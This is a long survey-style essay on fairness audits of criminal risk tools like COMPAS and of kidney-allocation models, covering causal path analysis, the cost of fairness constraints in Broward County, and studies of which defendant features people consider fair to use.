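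By a standard result from learning theory, if a person follows one of H possible rules without slips, (1/α)·(ln H + ln(1/β)) answers are enough to find a rule with an error rate of at most α, with probability at least 1 − β. The two-feature table above has six cells, so it allows 2⁶ = 64 yes-or-no rules. Learning one of them to within 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at most 144 answers. With 50 answers, the guaranteed error is about 14%. If the person may also use sex, age and race, there are 108 cells and the bound rises to about 1,560 answers. So 50 profiles per person come fairly close to identifying a rule based on priors and charge alone, but only if the researcher already knows that the person uses nothing else.

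### Learning from disagreement and ratings

Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, returned to verdicts of agree or disagree, because people without expertise may be unable to say what score a defendant should have. If someone disagrees with an 8, the score they have in mind could be any of the other nine. Disagreement rates are still enough to calculate calibration and accuracy equality exactly. Accuracy equality requires the system to match the person's private labels equally often in each group. For equal opportunity, disagreement rates give only a range. Suppose a tool labels 40% of a group high risk and a person disagrees with 30% of the high-risk labels. The tool's true positive rate, measured against that person's own labels, could be anything from 32% to 100%.

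Telukunta and Nadendla tested their estimates on the same 400 participants, assuming that these people had seen the COMPAS labels, which they had not. The average error was 12 points for equal opportunity, 17 for equality of false positive rates and 15 for what they call the overall misclassification rate. Some of the true values also fell outside the calculated ranges. One cause is a mistake in the derivation. The misclassification rate is one minus the true positive rate, so a lower limit on the true positive rate gives an upper limit on the misclassification rate. They print it as another lower limit, and this is the measure with more values outside the ranges. They suggest that values may fall outside the ranges because people do not follow the rules of probability, but that can't be the reason, since the ranges come from counting answers and hold however people reason.

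The next study used no private label. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, recruited 85 people online to rate the fairness of a model that predicts whether a patient will accept a donated kidney, and used the answers of 75. Each participant looked at ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, and rated the model from 1 to 7, overall and by age, sex and race. The researchers assumed that a rating reflects a weighted sum of six group-fairness gaps, and searched for the weights that best fitted all the participants' ratings. Accuracy equality got the largest weight, between 0.38 and 0.48 depending on the attribute, usually followed by equality of false positive rates. Equal opportunity got almost no weight.

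The low weight on equal opportunity may come from the design. Each set of ten recipients included at least one who got the kidney, and the printed example has exactly one. With only one such patient, one of the two groups has no true positive rate to compare. Two of the six measures also overlap completely, because the misclassification rate is again one minus the true positive rate. Their gaps between the groups have opposite signs, so equal weights on the two cancel out, and we cannot tell from the ratings how much people care about either. The search also failed to converge properly when it started from equal weights.

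*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) applies the same algorithm to UPAT, another model for kidney placement. The estimated public rating was 7 (completely fair) for race and gender, but 1 (completely unfair) for age. The paper considers the differences by age clinically justified and advises the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs organ matching in the United States, to explain them better to the public. Telukunta (2025), in *Topics on AI Fairness Preferences in Kidney Transplantation*, puts more of the burden on designers, arguing that they should align such systems with what society considers fair. Under the original definition, a system is at fault if it departs from the auditor's rule. When the auditors are members of the public and the designers have medical reasons for their choices, someone has to decide whether the model or the public's rule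 should change.

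## Court data analysed with a chosen set of allowed features

An analyst can study a court's decisions without an auditor's complete rule by naming the features that may justify different outcomes, such as prior count, and working out how much of the gap between groups they account for. Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders took this approach in a 2013 paper whose title separates "explainable" from "illegal" discrimination. Makhlouf and colleagues report that Žliobaitė later called such tests conditional measures, in contrast to absolute measures, which make no allowance for legitimate explanations.

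The 2013 paper also proposed a correction called local massaging. As Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues describe it in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), the method divides people into strata by a legitimate feature and changes some decisions within each. Within a stratum, both groups then have the same detention rate, and the total number of detainees is unchanged.

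Suppose judges in the invented county detain 36% of group A and 18% of group B, and the analyst allows only prior count to explain the difference.

| Priors | Group | People | Detained before | Detained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A | 600 | 120 (20%) | 90 (15%) |
| | B | 800 | 90 (11%) | 120 (15%) |
| 3+ | A | 400 | 240 (60%) | 220 (55%) |
| | B | 200 | 90 (45%) | 110 (55%) |
| All | A | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 310 (31%) |
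| | B | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 230 (23%) |

The gap shrinks from 18 points to 8. The 8 points remain because 40% of group A but only 20% of group B have 3+ priors, and the detention rate for people with that many priors is 40 points higher than for people with fewer (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). The analyst counts these 8 points as explained, but they are fair only if prior count is a good reason to detain someone. The method also assumes that the pooled rates, 15% and 55%, are the right ones. If the judges had been too harsh on group A, the remedy would be to release more of its members, and detaining 50 more people from group B would treat those people unfairly too.

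### What three constraints cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much public safety a court gives up when it accepts a fairness constraint. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If D is 1 for detention and 0 for release, the value of a decision rule is the average of

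D(p − c).

The best rule therefore detains everyone whose p is at least c. A court with c = 0.2 is only just willing to detain five people, each with a 20% risk, to prevent one violent crime.

The researchers proved that the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group under statistical parity, and for each group within each stratum under conditional statistical parity. Local massaging also produces thresholds for each group within each stratum, but generally not the best ones, because it keeps the number of detainees in each stratum fixed. The court could often prevent more crime by moving some detentions from one stratum to another.

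To estimate the downsides, the researchers selected 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's records. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years free without such an arrest. They fitted their own risk model on every available feature except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and adding race did not improve it.

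Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share whom COMPAS scored 5 or higher. For conditional statistical parity, the researchers allowed only the number of prior convictions (a figure caption in the paper calls them prior arrests), grouped as 0, 1–2, 3–4 and 5 or more. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

With a single threshold and no constraint, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% and 14%, respectively. The next table compares each constrained rule with this unconstrained rule. "Low risk" means below the single threshold.

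| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The loss from the constraint depends on which features are listed as legitimate. With an empty list, the constraint is statistical parity and the loss is 9%. With prior convictions on the list, the loss is 4%. If the list includes every feature in the model, the constraint has no effect.

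Any rule based only on the prior-conviction bins satisfies the constraint automatically. But the researchers' model also uses age and sex, which may be distributed differently by race within a bin, so the constraint can still worsen outcomes. A court can satisfy it by ignoring age and sex, or by using them with a different threshold for each race in each bin. The 4% estimate is for the second option. The first cannot do better at the same detention rate, because the second is the best of all the rules that satisfy the constraint. The first would be easier to defend in law, however. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific thresholds to face strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard that US courts apply.

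Part of the 4% may also come from the last bin, which groups defendants with five convictions and defendants with thirty. If Black defendants in that bin have longer records on average, equalising detention rates there disregards a difference in the one feature the researchers allowed.

### The reply that the cost is overstated

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that figures like these measure the wrong loss, because a constraint may make predictions of rearrest less accurate, but society cares about new crimes. US police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct. If arrest records therefore exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend, a constraint that lowers their predicted risk could make the predictions more accurate about actual crime. The paper concedes that this correction could go too far, but says it does not reduce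 safety if it is about as large as the bias in arrests, or smaller.

The paper's own experiment only weakly supports this. A program tried many versions of a prediction model and found one that gave low-risk labels to Black defendants and everyone else at nearly the same rate. That version wrongly labelled 3 people high risk and 421 low risk, while the most accurate version wrongly labelled 90 high risk and 231 low risk. (The paper swaps its definitions of false positive and false negative partway through, and these figures follow the definitions in its conclusion.) Because the same people were rearrested in both cases, the version with nearly equal rates also correctly labelled 190 fewer people high risk, which brings the total to 277 fewer high-risk labels.

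The comparison therefore mixes the effect of parity with the effect of general leniency, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the detention rate at 30% under every rule. The same thing happened in an earlier mortgage study that shares an author with the paper, where a constraint on approval rates raised approvals by 165% for Black applicants and by 6% for everyone else.

The argument about arrests depends on the size of the bias, not on this experiment. The paper estimates that Black defendants get COMPAS scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and cites another study that found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. Neither figure compares arrests with crimes committed, so they don't show how large the correction should be.

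The objection also applies less to the 2017 study than to most, because the study counted only arrests for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp that found the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. The reply disputes this, but its clearest figures concern drug arrests. The reply also tested statistical parity and equalised odds but not conditional statistical parity, so it offers no alternative to the 4% estimate.

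Another argument in the reply is that many models usually predict equally well, so a developer can often find one with a smaller racial gap without losing accuracy. That is plausible for a tool as imprecise as COMPAS, since a standard statistical model can predict more accurately. But in the paper's own search, accuracy fell as the gap narrowed.

### An audit among people with prior crimes

*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* tested the labels that COMPAS had actually given, whereas the constraints above concern rules that a court might adopt. Its auditors compared Black defendants with everyone else and allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points in the share scored medium or high. The gap was 26 points overall and 25 points among defendants with at least one prior offence. They concluded that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants, even among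 those with prior offences.

The auditors grouped defendants only by whether they had any prior offences. Those groups are so broad that even a tool that used only the number of priors could fail the audit. ProPublica's regression is better evidence of a racial gap because it controlled for the number of priors and the charge degree.

The auditors also treated charge degree as if it were a protected attribute, comparing misdemeanour defendants with felony defendants, and called the results rather fair. But by most accounts a felony charge is a reason for a higher score, so a small gap between the two groups is not obviously a merit in a risk tool.

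### Tracing race through prior record and charge

All these tests treat a defendant's prior count as given. A causal analysis also asks how race may have affected that count. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, set out a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. In their diagram for Broward County, race may influence juvenile offence counts, prior count and charge degree, because of bias in policing and the courts. All of these may influence rearrest and the risk prediction. Age and sex are associated with race but not caused by it.
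2. Sort the paths from race to the prediction into three kinds: direct, indirect (through juvenile counts, priors and charge) and spurious (through age and sex).
3. Decide which paths may carry a difference between groups. In US law, a business can defend a practice that harms one group more than another by showing that the practice is necessary to the business. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore call the allowed paths the business necessity set.
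4. Check each path. If it is outside the set, race must have no effect on the prediction along it. If it is inside, the effect on the prediction must equal the effect on the real outcome along the same path.

Earlier methods also removed the forbidden effects, but they let the allowed ones take any value. The second half of step 4 limits the allowed effects, so a tool can use prior count but must not exaggerate the racial difference that prior count produces.

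To measure the effects, write A = 0 for white and A = 1 for non-white defendants. Let D₁ be the label a person would have received if non-white. Let D₁* be the label if the person were non-white but had the juvenile counts, priors and charge of a white person. With signs chosen so that the three effects add up, they are

direct: P(D₁* = 1 ∣ A=0) − P(D = 1 ∣ A=0)

indirect: P(D₁ = 1 ∣ A=0) − P(D₁* = 1 ∣ A=0)

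spurious: P(D = 1 ∣ A=1) − P(D₁ = 1 ∣ A=0).

The middle terms cancel, leaving P(D=1 ∣ A=1) − P(D=1 ∣ A=0), the ordinary statistical parity gap. If the diagram is right and leaves out no common causes, all three can be calculated from court records.

Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that allows differences due to age and sex but not the direct or indirect effects of race. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins. A positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants. The last column is for a prediction they adjusted to meet that court's rule.

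| Path | Rearrest within two years | COMPAS | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Through juvenile counts, priors and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 2.0 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden paths. It might also fail in a court that allowed prior offences and charge degree, because the effect through those features is 7.7 points for COMPAS and 5.1 for rearrest, although the margins of error just overlap.

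The 6-point direct effect is harder to interpret. Plečko and Bareinboim say it clearly violates the legal ban on disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of race, but it may be an indirect effect through features missing from the data. COMPAS does not use race as an input, and most of the more than 100 factors it draws on are missing from ProPublica's file. In this diagram, any effect of race through a missing factor, such as employment or housing, counts as direct.

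### From an empty set to a full one

The business necessity set also connects statistical parity and predictive parity, which usually conflict. If the set is empty, every effect must be zero, so the total gap is zero and the prediction satisfies statistical parity. If the set is full, the prediction must reproduce every effect that race has on the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim show that a score equal to the true probability of the outcome, given race and all the other features, does this and also satisfies predictive parity.

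For example, suppose that belonging to group A adds one prior offence to a person's record on average, and that each prior raises the chance of rearrest by 5 percentage points. Priors then raise group A's rearrest rate by 5 points. Predictive parity requires the predictions to include all of that difference, while statistical parity requires them to include none of it.

The researchers tested this on the Broward data by making adjusted predictions with four sets of allowed features: none, age and sex only, prior record and charge only, and all of these. As expected, the empty set gave the smallest gap in statistical parity and the largest in predictive parity. The full set did the reverse and gave more accurate predictions. The other two sets fell in between, but allowing age and sex made little difference. The trade-off between the two kinds of parity therefore depends mostly on whether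 the court allows juvenile counts, prior count and charge degree.

The test treats those features as a single group. A court that wanted to allow prior count but exclude charge degree would need a more detailed diagram. Prosecutors may bring a more serious charge because of someone's record, so one path in that diagram would run from race to prior count to charge degree to prediction. The court would have to decide whether to allow that path, because it passes through both features. The procedure can handle such cases, but the number of paths may grow quickly with the number of features.

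Statistical parity is also a weaker requirement than an empty set of allowed features. A tool could have a 5-point effect against non-white defendants through prior record and a direct 5-point effect in their favour. There would be no overall gap, but the tool would still fail the empty-set rule on both paths.

The data don't determine which features should be allowed. Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice for the imagined court arbitrary. *Task 2* (2024), a worked code example with the same kind of diagram and the same court records, makes the opposite choice, so a tool that satisfied one example could fail the other. *Task 2* allows the path through juvenile counts, priors and charge, and forbids the direct path and the one through age and sex. Its program trains a neural network with a penalty for each effect that differs from its target. The target is zero for a forbidden path and the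 effect on actual rearrest for an allowed one.

### When the causal diagram is uncertain

Plečko and Bareinboim chose their diagram from background knowledge, but *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also uses the data to narrow the choice. Its method searches for every diagram that fits the statistical pattern in the records, including diagrams with unrecorded common causes. It then removes those that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a charge influences someone's race. For each remaining diagram, it draws thousands of complete models that fit the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports a range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with known answers, the ranges contained the true values.

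On the Broward records, this gave very different results from the earlier analysis, although Bareinboim is an author of both. The table compares the effect of race on a high score in three analyses. They code race and the score somewhat differently, so the totals are not directly comparable.

| Analysis | Direct | Through priors and charge | Through other associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* | 12–19% | Held fixed | Held fixed |
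| Plečko and Bareinboim | 6.0 points | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Rho and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 23.5–27.7 points |

In the 2025 diagram that Rho and colleagues used, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score. Race is correlated with priors and high scores only because of unrecorded common causes, such as the area where someone lives. Changing a person's race would then leave their score unchanged, so COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race, even though the gap between groups is about 25 points. In Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram, COMPAS fails on two paths. A court that accepted the 2025 diagram and allowed race to affect the score only through priors and charge would find no such effect.

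The 2025 range for race is only 4 points wide, but it leaves out any doubt about the diagram itself, because the researchers kept a single diagram for race after applying their background knowledge. The ranges for age and sex are much wider. The direct effect of being over 30 rather than younger lies between a 24-point drop in the chance of a high score and no effect. The indirect effect of being male lies between a 6-point drop and a 17-point rise.

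Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect in an algorithm's output should still count as unfair when nobody knows all the variables behind it.

### Is the path through prior arrests fair?

People who agree on the diagram might still disagree about whether the path through prior record is fair. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that US police concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods, where residents are often disproportionately non-white and poor. People there may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Oneto and Chiappa therefore question whether this path is fair, and conclude that equal error rates and predictive parity were the wrong tests for COMPAS. A perfect predictor of rearrest would pass both tests and still reflect the full effect of unequal policing.

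They use police searches to illustrate the problem. If officers search minority drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, those searches should find contraband less often. Comparing success rates can therefore reveal a double standard, because the outcome is what officers found. But if a developer trains a model on records of whom the police searched, predictive parity would show only that the model's predictions match police behaviour, including any double standard, equally well in each group.

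The same doubt applies to step 4 of the business necessity procedure. If a court allows the path through prior record, the prediction must match the effect of that path on recorded rearrest, which is 5.1 points in Broward. If police patrols inflate both the priors and the later arrests, the court has allowed that inflation too. Oneto and Chiappa add that a path may be only partly fair. A court might believe, for example, that policing accounts for half of the 5.1 points, but it can only include the whole path in the allowed set or leave it out.

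Oneto and Chiappa also say that a data set alone may not be enough to decide whether a path is fair. The decision takes ethical judgement and knowledge of how the police and courts work. Supporters of using prior record can accept this and still argue that a conviction for a serious crime gives a court real information about the person, regardless of where the police patrolled.

### Choosing features to pass the test

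A designer who chooses which features count as legitimate can often determine the result. Statisticians distinguish two errors in choosing features. Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analyst leaves out a feature that properly explains a difference, which makes a fair tool look unfair. An auditor may make this error by comparing defendants without accounting for their criminal records. Included-variable bias occurs when an analyst controls for a feature that does not justify the difference, which hides a real disparity.

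Suppose a tool labels everyone in a county's north district high risk and no one elsewhere. In this county, 70% of group A and 20% of group B live in that district, and living there is unrelated to the chance of rearrest. The tool's maker lists district as a legitimate feature. The tool then passes conditional statistical parity, because it labels both groups at the same rate within the north district and at the same rate elsewhere. But without good reason, it labels a 50 percentage point larger share of group A than of group B high risk.

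Most real features are harder to classify as allowed or not allowed. A felony charge may predict rearrest only a little, while a tool gives it heavy weight. An auditor can excuse all of that weight by holding charge degree fixed, or none of it by leaving charge degree out of the allowed set.

One remedy is to adjust only for estimated risk. The auditor uses all the available features to estimate each person's chance of rearrest, r, and then checks whether

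P(D=1 ∣ r, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ r, A=b)

for every value of r. A feature can then excuse a disparity only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In the example, district does not affect r, so 70% of group A and 20% of group B have the label at each level of risk, and the tool fails.

The auditor has to make this estimate independently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant while claiming to detain anyone with a risk of at least 30%. In their example, 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The decision-maker uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and scores them all 20%, so none reaches the threshold. The scores are calibrated, since Black and white defendants scored 20% reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who adjusts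 for these scores finds equal treatment, but one who estimates everyone's risk from prior arrests can find white defendants with a 40% risk who go free while Black defendants with the same risk stay in jail.

A less obvious way to get the same result is to add random noise to the favoured group's risk estimates and then refit the scores to the outcomes. The new scores remain calibrated but cluster around the group's average, below the threshold. Someone who sees only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether whoever made the scores hid information or never had it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say there is no evidence that any organisation has done this deliberately, but carelessness could have a similar effect.

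Adjusting for estimated risk assumes that the estimate measures what the court cares about. Suppose that 30% of people in both groups reoffend, but the police catch two-thirds of the reoffenders in group A and one-third in group B. The estimated risks are then 20% and 10%. A tool that labels everyone above 15% as high risk labels all of group A and none of group B. It passes the test because nobody in group A has the same estimated risk as anyone in group B, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

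Using more features can make this problem worse. The 2026 reply quotes a 2024 paper in which Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood predicts arrests better but crimes worse. An auditor who puts every available feature into the risk estimate would then excuse harsher treatment of the less dangerous person.

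A feature can also predict better for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that stable housing might be a weaker predictor for minority defendants than for white ones. A model that includes race can in principle account for this, but using race raises legal difficulties. Developers often drop the unevenly predictive feature instead, which can discard information that helps distinguish low-risk people from high-risk ones.

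A judge who thinks a more serious charge deserves a harsher response, whether or not it predicts rearrest, would reject the adjustment even if the risk estimates were perfect.

These problems are a reason not to let a tool's maker choose the allowed features. Plečko and Bareinboim expect law and social consensus to determine the business necessity set. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* proposes that once a tool has produced a discriminatory result, its provider should have to prove that the data and the outcome variable are adequate. Both arrangements require access to the tool itself because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue, no one can tell from scores and outcomes alone which information the maker discarded.

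## What people say when asked which features should count

Some researchers have asked people whether a feature is fair to use, looking for the kind of social consensus that Plečko and Bareinboim rely on. Others have shown people pairs of defendants and asked whether the two deserve the same treatment. Most people accept a defendant's own record and current charge as grounds for a decision, but they agree much less about which defendants are alike.

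### Ratings of single features

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Participants read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail, and that the program considered a certain kind of information. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using that information was fair. A survey firm recruited 380 of them to resemble the US population. The other 196, whose ratings appear in the table, were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The larger group ranked the ten in a similar order but agreed less.

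| Information about the defendant | Mean rating | Fair (5–7) | Unfair (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
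| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

The researchers measured agreement as 1 − H/ln 3, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is the share of people giving each answer ("fair", "neutral" or "unfair"). The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers split evenly three ways. Agreement was 0.78 for current charges and 0.75 for the defendant's own criminal history, but no more than 0.29 for any other feature. The shares in the table are easier to interpret, because this measure can be lower for a clear majority than for an even two-way split. Substance abuse gets 0.28 although 68% called it fair, but it would get 0.37 if half had answered "fair" and half "unfair".

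These categories only roughly match the features in a fair-outcome rule. The researchers illustrated "current charges" with a COMPAS question about whether the defendant faces a misdemeanour, a non-violent felony or a violent felony, which is close to charge degree. Their example for "criminal history" was the number of times the defendant had violated parole, rather than the number of prior offences.

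Approving of a feature also leaves most of the rule undecided. The two auditors in the first section, for example, could both give prior offences and charge degree a 7 and still disagree about how the rule should treat a felony defendant with one prior.

### Why people call a feature fair

To investigate the reasons behind the ratings, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew up eight properties from law and philosophy and asked participants to rate how far each feature had each property. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a "fair" rating change when someone rates a property one point higher.

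| Property of the feature | Odds of "fair" multiply by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Officials can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It can be a result of belonging to a protected group | 1.03 (not significant) |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
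| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Of the properties people rated, relevance had the largest effect on whether they called a feature fair. Someone who rated a feature's relevance at 6 had about 15 times the odds of calling it fair as someone who rated it at 3, if their other ratings were the same. The two properties most closely related to discrimination had no significant effect.

A single model using only the eight ratings correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' judgements, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about whether a feature has a given property. If so, better data might settle many disputes about which features should count.

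That conclusion depends heavily on relevance, and "relevant for making this decision" is close in meaning to "fair to use in making it". The researchers did check that people rated the properties much the same way when they weren't asked about fairness. But one person may call a criminal record relevant because they think it predicts rearrest, and another because they think it shows what the defendant deserves. Better data on rearrest would address only the first reason.

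Participants agreed least about cause and effect. On the scale above, agreement was below 0.5 for every causal property, whatever the feature, and below 0.2 for the two about protected groups. A court would therefore have trouble getting public backing for a causal diagram like those in the previous section.

### When people learn what a feature does

The 2018 participants were not told whether using a feature would widen the gap between racial groups. For *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether each feature in ProPublica's file was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a higher risk rating.

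| Feature | Fair | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it raises the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Charge degree | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

To accept a rule with two features, people must accept both. If 95% accept prior offences and 85% accept charge degree, then between 80% and 85% accept both. If people know that both features widen the racial gap, the share who accept both falls to between 52% and 69%. The lower range probably applies to Broward, where Plečko and Bareinboim estimated that juvenile counts, priors and charge together raise the rearrest rate for non-white defendants by 5 points.

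The researchers used these answers to define a model's fairness as the share of people who accept every feature in it. They trained a model on each of the 512 combinations of nine features. The most accurate model predicted rearrest correctly 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of the workers accepted all its features. A model that used only prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% accepted it. When people judge features without knowing their effects, adding a feature can never raise this score, so a model with no features scores 100%. The measure can rank lists of features, but it can't show that a list leaves out something a fair decision needs.

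### Who is answering

Political views affect how willing people are to accept features, but not which ones they prefer. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 people in the United States to rate how fair it is to use eight features from ProPublica's data in bail decisions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants ranked the features in the same order, but left-leaning participants rated every feature lower. A panel from either group would therefore accept prior offences before age, but the two panels could disagree about which features are fair enough to use.

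Personal experience of similar decisions, such as attending a bail hearing, also affected the ratings. But only about 19 participants were Black, and the researchers had sized the sample to detect only large differences for a group that small. The survey therefore gives little information about the views of the people the racial gap affects most.

People can also change their minds as they think further. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating model and chose which features mattered for judging its fairness. They picked both protected and unprotected features. Some changed their ranking as they worked through the task, so a rating given in a short survey may be only a first impression.

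### Different labels for similar defendants

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked participants to judge outcomes for real people. From Maryland court records, they took 14 pairs of defendants with criminal histories they considered highly similar. A model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether the difference was fair. In the pair that the paper prints, both defendants faced a violent charge below felony level and each had 15 previous arrests, but the low-risk defendant had one previous conviction and the high-risk defendant had two.

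All 234 participants saw the class of the current charge, the type of offence, and the numbers of arrests and convictions. Three of the four groups also saw one demographic fact.

| Extra fact shown | Participants | Answers of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 54.0% |
| Sex | 56 | 54.2% |
| Race | 57 | 55.9% |
| Age group | 60 | 58.5% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that including age, sex or race makes a similarity function worse. They reasoned that if two defendants really are alike, people should call it unfair to give them opposite labels, so each answer of "fair" counts against the function that matched them. They advise including age and sex in the function and leaving out race.

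The null result doesn't support that advice. It is the same for race and sex, so it can't justify including one and excluding the other. It is also imprecise. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of showing age would run from about zero to a rise of 9 points. The real interval is wider because each participant gave 14 answers.

A significant result would also have been hard to interpret, because every group saw the same 14 pairs. The two defendants differed in race, sex and age group in ten of them. Suppose that learning the defendants' ages had persuaded everyone that the different labels were fair. That would suggest that age is a relevant difference and belongs in the similarity function, which would then no longer treat those two people as alike. But under their test, the researchers would have taken the same answers as evidence against including age. To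 test a function that uses age, they would have needed pairs of defendants whom that function treats as similar.

An average can also hide opposing effects. Participants could explain their answers, and 66 of the explanations mentioned age. In 41 of these, the participant used age to justify the different labels, often because a younger person seemed riskier. In another 11, the participant cited age as a reason the labels were unfair, for example because an older person's conviction might be decades old. Race came up in 13 explanations, and in 11 of them the participant called the labels unfair and disregarded race. These numbers are small and come only from participants who chose to write something.

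The arguments for including age and sex are mainly about law and policy. US courts scrutinise rules based on race most strictly, followed by sex and then age. Nguyen and colleagues add that young people and men are more often violent. They argue against including race with an example of two defendants who differ only in race but get opposite labels. A function that included race might place the two so far apart that an audit would miss the problem. Including sex creates the same risk for a man and a woman with identical records, but the researchers think giving those two different scores need not be unfair.

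When Nguyen and colleagues asked participants which features a model should take as inputs, 91.5% accepted criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. An auditor might reasonably use a feature that the model should not. But if the auditor's similarity function includes age, a tool can give a 20-year-old a higher score than a 50-year-old with the same record and still pass, even though most participants did not want a model to use age.

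The most striking figure is the 54% in the group that saw no demographic facts. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the function should include the criminal-history features and used this group only as a baseline. By their own reasoning, the function failed more than half the time in this group. Either many participants thought that a detail such as a second conviction justified the opposite label, or they didn't accept that similar people must get the same label. So participants who agreed that criminal history should count still didn't agree on which criminal histories are alike.

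### How large a gap to accept

A similarity standard also has to state how differently a tool may score people who are alike. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked about this separately, using defendants from ProPublica's file. In the first study, ten people judged whether a risk tool should treat two defendants similarly, for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. They saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah then fitted a weighted distance to the majority answers for each group, counting two defendants as similar if their distance is at most 1.

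In the second study, 30 Black participants judged pairs of similar Black defendants and 30 white participants judged pairs of similar white defendants. Each participant saw 200 pairs with risk scores between 0 and 1 and said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. The chance of accepting a gap fell to 50% at 0.039 for the typical Black participant and at 0.063 for the typical white participant. Under a stricter summary requiring 90% acceptance, the limits were 0.035 and 0.060.

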